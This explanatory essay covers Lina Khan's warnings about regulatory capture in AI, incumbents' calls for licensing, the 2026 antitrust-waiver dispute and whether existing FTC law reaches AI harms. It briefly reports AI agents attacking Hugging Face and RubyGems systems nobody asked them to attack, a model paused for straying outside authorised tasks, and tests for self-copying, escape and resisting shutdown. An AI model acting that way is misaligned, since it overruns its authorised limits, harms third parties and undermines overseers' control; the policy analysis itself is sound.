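# Lina Khan on regulatory capture in AI and incumbents' calls for licensing

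## Who is Lina Khan, and what did AI companies ask for in 2023?

Lina Khan is an American legal scholar who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, from June 2021 to January 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about six months some of the companies building such systems were asking Congress to regulate them. Khan has warned that leading AI companies can turn regulation to their advantage. She also believes that existing law already covers much of what they do, and she wants AI development to stay open to new competitors.

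Khan became known as a student in 2017, when the *Yale Law Journal* published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", her critique of how US courts judged monopoly. For decades the courts had asked mainly whether a company's conduct raised prices for consumers, and Amazon did well on that test because its prices were low. Khan argued that courts using this test overlooked Amazon's willingness to forgo profits for years to gain market share, and its ownership of a marketplace and delivery network that many of its rivals depended on. She later worked for the House subcommittee that investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and taught at Columbia Law School, before President Biden made her FTC chair at the age of 32. Since January 2025 she has returned to Columbia and, late that year, helped lead the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, then mayor-elect of New York City. She now speaks about AI as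 a private citizen, without the power of a federal agency.

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. It pursues companies that mislead or mistreat their customers, for instance through false advertising or careless handling of personal data. It also challenges mergers and sues monopolists, work it shares with the Justice Department. Companies must report large mergers before completing them, but otherwise the agency mostly acts after the conduct it objects to has occurred. It can demand documents, sue, and hold a company to the terms of a settlement for years. It has no power to license AI, so developers don't need its permission to train or release a model.

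### OpenAI asks for a licence

Licensing here means requiring companies to get government permission before they develop or release certain AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for such a rule on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he summarises his plan when Senator John Kennedy asks each witness to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards made up of tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

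Senator Jon Ossoff of the Senate Judiciary Committee pressed Altman on which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be based on compute, the amount of computing work that goes into a model. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, though he thought it would be harder to write. He gave two examples offhand: the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for models that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for those that existed then. Artificial general intelligence loosely means an AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

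Altman said more than once that he wanted to spare small firms. He told Senator Peter Welch of the Senate Judiciary Committee that regulators should be strictest with OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and should avoid a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted lighter rules for startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold, but not a full exemption, since a smaller model could still cause great harm. "Open source" here includes models that are more precisely called open-weights. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, so that others can run and adapt the model. Developers cannot in practice undo publication, because they cannot recall the copies.

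Six days after the hearing, Altman took the idea further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, which the three men called "burdensome".

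They also floated an agreement, backed by a new organisation, to cap how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. The cap would slow development for the sake of safety, but it would also be an agreement among rivals to hold back their products, which is the sort of arrangement the FTC exists to investigate.

### Microsoft agrees, IBM does not

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which used it to develop its GPT models. On 25 May 2023, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI*, a blueprint with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. Smith and his colleagues wanted different rules for different layers of the technology. They thought existing law was often enough for applications. For example, a bank that may not discriminate when it grants mortgages may not do so with AI's help either. They wanted a new regulator and licensing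 requirements for the most powerful models. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, have internal and external experts test the model before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

Microsoft also proposed a second licence, for the data centres where such models run. Operators would have to meet security conditions and, in sensitive cases, find out who was using the models. They might also report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft is one of the world's biggest data centre operators, so it was proposing a licence for its own line of business. It said that smaller operators could qualify and that developers could build their own facilities. It is harder to see how a powerful open-weights model could qualify, because the blueprint depends on monitoring after release and on licensed data centres, and a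 developer who has published the weights can't control who runs the model or where.

That September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee where Altman had testified. Their framework, which Congress did not enact, also proposed licensing under an independent oversight body.

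IBM took a different position at the May hearing. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Her opening statement, in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), proposed the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, clear guidance on which uses those are, disclosure whenever a person is dealing with an AI system, and impact assessments for high-risk uses, including tests for bias. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She did not want to delay work on present harms, and existing regulators had told the public that they could already act in their own fields. She conceded to Senator Chris Coons that those regulators were short of money and legal powers, and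 later told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency.

After the hearing, Montgomery (2023) took a firmer line again in an opinion piece for *The Hill*. She urged Congress to make good use of existing agencies rather than create new ones, and she wanted rules that would keep a few large companies from controlling AI. IBM had its own interests too. It sold AI to other businesses and was not among the leaders in the largest models, so it had little to gain from a licence that suited the companies that were. But its testimony shows that only part of the industry asked for licences.

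### The case for checking before release

Most law acts after harm is done. If a company cheats its customers, a court or regulator makes it pay, and other companies take note. That works well enough when money can repair the damage and there will be a next time to do better. The safety argument for licensing is that some AI harms would meet neither condition. If a model helped someone make and release a new pathogen, damages would not bring back the dead, and they would exceed what any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter too little. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control, or thieves put its weights online, no regulator could order it off the market. In such cases even quick, competent enforcement would come too late, and the only useful check is one made before release. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave this reason in the OpenAI post, writing that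 with existential risk possible, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, "we can't just be reactive".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the companies, told the same hearing that the big technology companies' preferred plan boiled down to "trust us", but he too wanted licensing. He proposed a system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, in which a company would have to show outside scientists that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before it reaches 100 million people. He also suggested releasing systems to a million or ten million people first, so that problems would surface while there was still time to act on them. Senator Hawley preferred to let injured people sue. In Hendrix's transcript, Marcus replies that litigation can take a decade or more, though he would have kept lawsuits as one tool among others.

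All this depends on tests that can find a danger before release, and the case was weaker on that point. Microsoft admitted that developers had sometimes learned the limits of what a model could do only through controlled releases to users. A licence based only on earlier tests would miss dangers discovered later, which is a good reason for the monitoring after release that both Smith and Marcus wanted. Congress would also have had to design a licence for dangerous models that nobody had yet seen. Microsoft reported that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, not capable enough to evade human oversight and resist being shut down. Supporters could answer that the purpose of acting early is to prepare for such models, and if the harm is irreversible, they are right that waiting for proof is a poor plan.

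### Why a request for regulation arouses suspicion

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulated industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Incumbents, the firms already established in a market, are usually in the best position to do this. In AI, they are the leading developers and the large technology companies that finance and supply them. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's transcript. Blumenthal praised Altman to reporters afterwards as "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI that criticizes the licensing plan.

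Incumbents' calls for licensing raise suspicion partly because a fixed cost is harder for small companies to bear. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a startup that takes in $20 million. The incumbent can come out ahead because, for a small sum, it also loses a competitor. Marcus argued for an agency but also warned the Senate Judiciary Committee about "regulatory capture", in which rules could become so heavy that "only the big players" could comply, while doing little to improve safety.

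AI companies also offered governments their expertise. Microsoft offered to help decide which models should need a licence and what a company must do to obtain one. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run such a scheme, Altman offered to send recommendations. Both offers were reasonable, since few people outside these companies knew the models well, but they would also have let the companies help draft the rules and choose the people who applied them. Blumenthal warned that the companies would outmanoeuvre a new agency that lacked its own scientists. Hawley went further and said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch, though four months later he put his name to a framework that included a new agency.

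Such suspicion is not evidence of a motive. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, told the senators that Altman was plainly sincere about the risks. But a sincere request can still produce a rule that protects the people who made it, so the rule's design matters more than Altman's sincerity. His exemptions for small firms partly address this concern. A startup building a product on OpenAI's model would have needed no licence, but that startup is OpenAI's customer. A firm trying to displace OpenAI would have to train a model about as strong as OpenAI's, which would put it over the licensing threshold.

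In the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Altman told Booker that only a few companies could build the most advanced models anyway, and he saw some benefit in that because a few developers are easier to watch than many. If training is already too expensive for nearly everyone, a licence adds little to the barrier. Yet less than a week later, he and his co-founders wrote in the OpenAI post that the cost of building superintelligence was falling each year and the number of groups trying was rising fast. If they were right, the licence would have affected competition more each year, and it would have most hindered newcomers who could at last afford to compete.

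## What has Khan said about AI companies that ask to be regulated?

Khan's essay on AI appeared in the *New York Times* on 3 May 2023, thirteen days before Altman called for licensing in his Senate testimony, so it can't be a reply to him. In a later talk at a Manhattan bookstore, she said that existing fraud laws applied to AI companies and that the FTC was worried about leading firms squeezing out their competitors. The trade publication CIO Dive, in its report on the talk, described the essay as a call to regulate generative AI. Khan was therefore not against regulating AI, but CIO Dive's report contains nothing from her about licensing.

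That autumn she toured Silicon Valley and spoke with Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, in front of founders and reporters. The introduction to the recording, Y Combinator's *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023), lists AI regulation and a "level playing field" for startups among the subjects, again without mentioning licensing. Neither text gives her opinion of Altman's plan, and her later warnings about capture don't establish what she thought in 2023.

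### Two investors who attacked the plan in 2023

Two venture capitalists did accuse AI companies of seeking capture that year. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast in July that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He expected the need for lawyers, policy staff and compliance checklists to keep out startups and open-source developers. His firm would not say which companies he meant.

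Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that lawyers and lobbyists had largely written it, and that the biggest banks remained as powerful as before. Their continued power is weak evidence that the law protected them, because they were already dominant when Congress passed it and nobody knows how they would have fared without it.

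Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark gave a better example at a conference that September. Benchmark had backed Tropos Networks, whose wireless technology many mayors hoped to use for free downtown wi-fi. By Gurley's account, Verizon and Comcast lobbied for bills in Pennsylvania that protected them from such competition, and similar rules soon spread to other states. He then showed the audience an article about Altman's testimony and said that the leading AI companies were disparaging open-source models "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat".

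Gurley's story was about an investment his own firm had made. Mollman (2023) pointed out in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* that venture capitalists may profit if the startups they fund can challenge the leaders. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away a leading open model. Anyone who discounts Altman's proposal because OpenAI might gain from it should discount these objections for the same reason.

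Khan shares Gurley's and Andreessen's suspicion of incumbents but draws a very different conclusion. Gurley credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington and wanted political donations disclosed immediately. Andreessen thought large companies would use heavy compliance rules to shut out the rest. Khan thinks startups need the government to enforce the law against dominant companies, which will otherwise decide who gets to compete.

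### The July 2026 interview

Khan gave her clearest warning about capture three years later, in a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman recorded on 14 July 2026 (*Lina Khan on AI and More*, Krugman 2026). Krugman asked whether the government might shut out a better Chinese model on national security grounds, or write contracts and rules to favour large companies that had helped pay for the president's projects. Khan called this "a huge concern". She said the chief executives had sat on the stage at the inauguration and had kept going back to the White House for dinners. She saw "a very serious risk of capture", in which the biggest companies use their access to get rules that favour them over startups with better ideas.

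Khan was warning about what could happen, and she named no rule that a company had already won in this way. She was answering a question about the Trump White House, not about companies that ask for licences, and her point would apply equally to a company that used its access to block a rule.

Earlier in the conversation she made a stronger claim about enforcement, saying that powerful companies with White House connections could "basically pay their way out of legal accountability". If so, an industry could gain as much from a lenient regulator as from a favourable rule, without needing to ask Congress for anything.

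### How companies can capture AI rules

Khan described to Krugman how political access can lead to regulatory capture. An essay on AI safety rules from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that such access helps large companies partly because they have already paid for lobbyists and built relationships with lawmakers. People who have not yet founded a company have no lobbyists.

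Compliance costs can protect an incumbent even if it has no connections in government, since a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would avoid this, taking $10 million from a company with $10 billion in revenue and $20,000 from one with $20 million. The cost of safety tests doesn't shrink with revenue, because a powerful model needs the same tests whoever built it. To protect small developers, a government would have to exempt them or pay for some of the testing. Khan told Krugman that favourable rules would come at the expense of startups, but she did not give compliance costs as the reason.

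Officials may also depend on the industry's expertise. The R Street Institute argues that companies can use that expertise to shape legal definitions so that the costs fall on others, or to win subsidies. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) objects to calling this "capture" because he thinks big business originated the rules.

In the interview, Khan made a related argument about government in general, not about AI rules. She said that agencies that rely on outside consultants fail to build abilities of their own, and that she had brought a team of technologists into the FTC. The same remedy would help an AI regulator, because staff who can test a model themselves don't have to take the developer's word for what it can do.

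Finally, companies can persuade a government to accept promises in place of law. Khan warned of this in October 2026, when she attacked self-regulation by technology companies. The R Street Institute, by contrast, would rather rely on insurers, voluntary standards bodies and competing private certifiers than on public rules, partly because it thinks public rules invite capture. It expects a careless certifier to lose credibility and then customers. That could work where the customers are the ones harmed, but it would work much less well for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, whose victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

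### The September 2026 dispute over antitrust relief

In September 2026 the leading companies again said that AI needed restraint, and this time one of them also wanted relief from competition law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

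Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could legally discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the talks but would not need to join them. Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, though neither reply Constantin quotes mentions the waiver.

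Amodei had a real problem to solve, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals. Each company therefore has a reason to keep racing, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. An agreement would remove that reason. But rivals who agree to delay better products, as under the cap on capability that Altman and his co-founders suggested in 2023, are also doing what a cartel does. Customers wait longer, and the companies face less pressure to compete.

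Khan wrote on X on 13 September that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). She added that debate over "new legal regimes" should not obscure this, because there was "no AI exemption" from existing law. Wright also mentions other people's warnings about regulatory capture, but in the parts of the post he quotes, Khan does not accuse anyone of it or refer to the waiver.

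Alvaro Bedoya, who had served with Khan as an FTC commissioner, made the "cartel" charge. He posted the same day that people should be deeply sceptical of the request, given the threat that open models posed to the companies. He called the talk of AI wiping out humanity a "hyperbolic strawman" that served to justify "a cartel of billionaire AI companies".

Bedoya is right that companies under pressure from cheaper rivals would welcome a slowdown. But a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would give open-model developers time to catch up, so it would protect the leaders only if some rule also restricted the others. His dismissal of the danger is less convincing, because the warning could still be true even if the companies may profit from it, and the agents' attacks had already happened.

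On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who now chairs the FTC, said that companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The regulations would keep newcomers out, while the exemption would let the incumbents cooperate. Ferguson named no company and said he was giving a personal opinion, but he was more specific than Khan had been about how regulation could protect incumbents.

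The more the companies wanted to coordinate, the more worrying their request was. Amodei spoke of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Customers would lose little if rivals only shared test results and warnings about security incidents, but could lose a lot if they agreed on release dates or limits to training. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

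Anthropic's position in the market gave critics another reason for doubt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the least to lose if everybody slows down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that companies would not lose ground by being careful, but the phrase could also mean that the leaders would keep their lead.

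By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would answer part of the cartel objection, because Congress would set the limits in public instead of rivals setting them in private. But the companies could still shape the text, and the costs could still fall hardest on small developers.

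### The White House accord

Before then, the companies had settled for a voluntary agreement much weaker than a law. On 29 September, AI leaders met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it a "constitution" and said that the industry would police itself. Asked whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

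Khan had just published another essay in the *New York Times*, whose title began "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books", according to the introduction to her NPR interview, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). On 4 October she said on ABC's *This Week* that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure". She recalled that social media companies had argued a decade earlier that existing rules no longer fitted their products, and had offered to police themselves. She said that Meta then concealed evidence that its products were harming children (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026).

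The comparison is a good reason to distrust unenforceable promises. It fits the accord less well in one respect, because Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. Evaluators with the same access as employees could make it harder for a company to hide what it knows, if they can publish what they find. But under a voluntary accord, the company can ask them to leave.

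Khan also doubted the FTC's new investigation of AI companies, which the agency had confirmed that week. She said Ferguson had stated that Trump alone decided what the agency would do, and her "best guess" was that the investigation might be a way to keep political leverage over the companies. She offered no direct evidence for this and cited only the administration's record of leniency towards corporate lawbreakers. This worry differs from the usual idea of regulatory capture because officials would be using the law to control the companies, although the public could lose out in either case.

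In the same interview, Khan still urged Congress to legislate on AI. Noah (2026) took a similar position in the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but he did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Have the rules favoured incumbents so far?

A rule can be good even if a company wants it out of self-interest. An airline might ask for strict safety inspections because they would burden a cheaper rival, and the inspections might still prevent crashes. To judge an AI rule, it helps more to know who has to comply, what compliance costs and who decides whether a company has complied than to know why a company wants the rule.

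New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A law with this kind of threshold burdens incumbents and spares most of their challengers. If the duties cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a developer just above the threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on them. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend nothing, but without the threshold it would have to spend half its revenue.

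Revenue, however, is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing to sell could train a very powerful model and still fall below a revenue threshold. A threshold based on computing power or capability, as Altman proposed in 2023, would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover OpenAI's most likely challengers. Legislators therefore have to weigh the risk of leaving dangerous models unregulated against the harm to competition.

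The federal government's actions in 2026 also affected the leading AI companies. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

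These restrictions do not seem to be a favour to the companies they affect. The administration's hostile response to the antitrust request also suggests that access to the White House does not get the leading companies whatever they want. The accord fits Khan's warning better, because it let the industry police itself.

Yet licensing could make the access that worries Khan more valuable if officials decide case by case instead of applying tests set out in law. Developers would then have good reason to court officials, and a large company can do that more easily than a startup. Khan touched on this in July, when she told Krugman that the White House had begun taking an interest in where and when companies released particular models. She did not say that any company had received special treatment.

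## What does "no AI exemption" mean, and is existing law enough?

Khan's phrase "no AI exemption" means that using AI does not excuse conduct that would otherwise be illegal. She argues that officials can act against AI companies now, under laws that mostly predate those companies. The companies had no chance to write these older laws, but they can still influence how officials enforce them. Some harms from AI may be legal, however, because the older laws have gaps.

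### From biased lending to rogue agents

"There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Khan said on 25 April 2023, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. That day, the FTC and three other federal bodies announced that they would apply existing law to automated systems. The others were the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and their main concern was discrimination. A few days later, Khan told Marketplace (2023) that existing laws "entirely apply", although AI would raise "questions of first impression", meaning points that no court had yet decided. In her *New York Times* essay of 3 May, she wrote that AI tools were "not exempt from existing rules", according to Reuters' *U.S. FTC to enforce law to curb risks of artificial intelligence* (2023).

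Over the next year she applied the phrase to competition law as well. In November 2023 she told a Stanford audience that antitrust law had no exemption for AI (Crawford, 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*). By April 2024 her list of conduct with no AI exemption covered collusion, price fixing, monopolisation and fraud (PYMNTS, *Regulators Not ‘Dazzled’ by AI Companies’ Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*).

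By autumn 2026 Khan was talking about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Her second *New York Times* essay, out by 1 October, was titled "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants", followed by "Use Them." On ABC three days later she named product liability, consumer protection, tort, cybersecurity and public nuisance laws. She called the idea of a "blanket exemption" for new technology "totally laughable", according to IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026). Much of the law she listed is state law, which the FTC does not enforce. Her argument, which had been about what her own agency would do, now also covered what courts, states and injured people could do.

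### What the law forbids

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act. Khan said in May 2024 that it bans "unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices", according to The Hill, via Slashdot.

A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. DoNotPay, for example, sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed in September 2024 to pay $193,000. Deception law can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour and then skips the tests, the FTC can sue. But it is much harder to use deception law against a developer that promises nothing.

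A practice can be unfair whatever the company said about it. Under a test Congress wrote into the law in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the injury outweighs any benefit to consumers or to competition. Suppose a developer knows that its AI agent sometimes empties users' bank accounts and sells it without telling them. The loss is substantial, users can't avoid a fault they don't know about, and it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify hiding it. The test would be much harder to apply to a model that helps millions of people and has a small, disputed chance of causing a catastrophe, because the FTC would have to show that the injury was likely and then weigh it against those benefits.

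Other laws apply to particular decisions, such as lending and hiring. A lender may not discriminate by race or sex, and must give specific reasons when it refuses credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders must give these reasons even when their algorithms are too complicated to explain. An employer can break employment law by using biased software to reject applicants, just as it can when a biased manager rejects them.

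Price fixing shows the limits of "no AI exemption" most clearly. Landlords who agree to let one program set their rents are making an illegal agreement, even if they never meet. But the law against price fixing requires an agreement. If each landlord's software separately learned that keeping rents high was profitable, tenants could be just as badly off and there might be no violation. The cause would be a gap already in the law rather than an exemption for AI.

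### Rite Aid and Rytr

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid fits the unfairness test well. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the company had not tested the system's accuracy and had used poor images. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl, and false matches were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Customers did not know about the system, so they could hardly avoid it.

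Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The order banned it from using facial recognition for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. According to the FTC, Khan cited the ban as an example of a "bright-line" rule at the agency's technology summit in January 2024, and promised that companies would have to delete models trained on illegally obtained data. The three commissioners then in office, all Democrats, supported the order. But it came three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, it included no fine, and the chain closed its last stores in October 2025, with most of the ban remaining. Deletion would also do little against an open-weights model that other people had already copied.

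The FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, divided the commissioners. One feature of the assistant turned a few words from the user into a detailed product review. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the reviews contained invented details and that some subscribers had produced thousands of them. It accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature.

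Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, dissented, objecting that the complaint did not allege anyone had posted one of these reviews. Ferguson also thought it wrong to condemn a tool with lawful uses because a customer might commit fraud with it. In December 2025 the FTC, which Ferguson now chaired, set the order aside. It said that the complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation.

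The disagreement matters for larger developers because Khan wanted liability to follow "capability and control". At the 2024 summit she said the agency would look upstream for whoever was driving or enabling the lawbreaking, as it had with the telephone companies that carried illegal robocalls. Under that approach, a developer could be liable for crimes its customers commit with its model. Ferguson's objection is reasonable when a customer chooses to misuse a general tool. It is much weaker when an agent attacks a computer system that nobody asked it to attack, because there is no dishonest customer to blame and the developer has the most control.

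### Can a penny-candy case stop a race?

Khan's most original legal argument rests on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court case. Keppel made cheap sweets and sold them in packs that worked like a small lottery. In one version, a few of the one-cent pieces had a penny hidden in the wrapper, so the child who picked one got the sweet free. The packs were popular with children, and some rival manufacturers lost sales because they thought it wrong to teach children to gamble and refused to copy them.

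The Court held that this was an unfair method of competition, even if it was not a crime. Keppel had forced its rivals to choose between losing business and adopting a practice that they were under "a powerful moral compulsion" to avoid. According to Wright, Khan's September 2026 post applied this reasoning to AI developers that take dangerous risks knowing that their competitors may feel forced to copy them.

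The case's appeal to Khan is easy to understand. A developer that runs a safety test may lose customers to one that skips it, and Amodei wanted governments to let companies coordinate to avoid this problem. If Khan is right, the FTC could forbid the dangerous practice for every company, and they would not need permission to make agreements with each other.

The argument is untested and would face difficulties in court. The justices in *Keppel* said that Section 5 did not make the FTC a censor of business morals. They relied on the scheme's exploitation of children and the long history of laws against gambling. Competition is usually supposed to produce better models quickly, so the FTC would have to define a much narrower offence, such as releasing an agent after tests had shown that it ignored its instructions. Finding a rival that had held back would also help. OpenAI might have been one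 in autumn 2026, when, according to IANS, it paused a model that fell short of the company's standards for staying within authorised tasks. If a competitor had released a model with the same fault and taken OpenAI's customers, the facts would be quite similar to those in *Keppel*.

Even then, later court decisions would be an obstacle. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against makers of a petrol additive and said the agency needed evidence of anticompetitive intent or of the lack of any legitimate business reason. An AI company could usually offer a business reason for releasing a product early.

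### Orders without fines

The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that is about to violate Section 5, so it does not always have to wait for harm. But developers don't have to tell the FTC what they plan to release, so it may learn of a danger only when something goes wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

The threat of having to pay afterwards is also limited, because a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine. For decades the FTC instead asked courts to make companies return the money they had taken, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that the provision it relied on allowed only orders to stop. The decision overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender. The FTC can still recover money for unfair or deceptive practices, but more slowly. It must win its own administrative case and then prove in court that a reasonable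 person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This process doesn't cover unfair methods of competition, so if the FTC won a *Keppel* case against an AI company, it could order the company to stop but would collect no money.

At Stanford in 2023, Khan acknowledged that the FTC had suffered major setbacks in court, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*. They included failed attempts to block purchases by Meta and Microsoft.

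### Who could charge a chief executive?

In the same September post, Khan wrote that "law enforcers" could charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. The FTC can't prosecute crimes, but it can name an executive in a civil case. It did so under Khan in 2022, when it alleged that the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about security problems for two years before a breach exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The order bound Rellas personally, and parts of it would still apply to him if he moved to another company. Khan probably had cases like this in mind when she told ABC that the FTC's cybersecurity work offered "readily available analogies".

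Only the Justice Department or a state or local prosecutor could bring a criminal charge, and it would usually depend on what the executive knew. Federal hacking law targets people who break into computers on purpose, so an executive could answer that nobody had told the agent to do it. An offence based on recklessness would fit better, because a prosecutor would need to show only that the executive knew of a serious risk and ignored it. This is why Khan, quoted by ABC News, stressed reports that the companies were "very much on notice". Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If managers knew about the first attack and changed nothing, their inaction would look reckless. Khan did not say that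 any particular executive had committed a crime, but she asked for investigations to find out.

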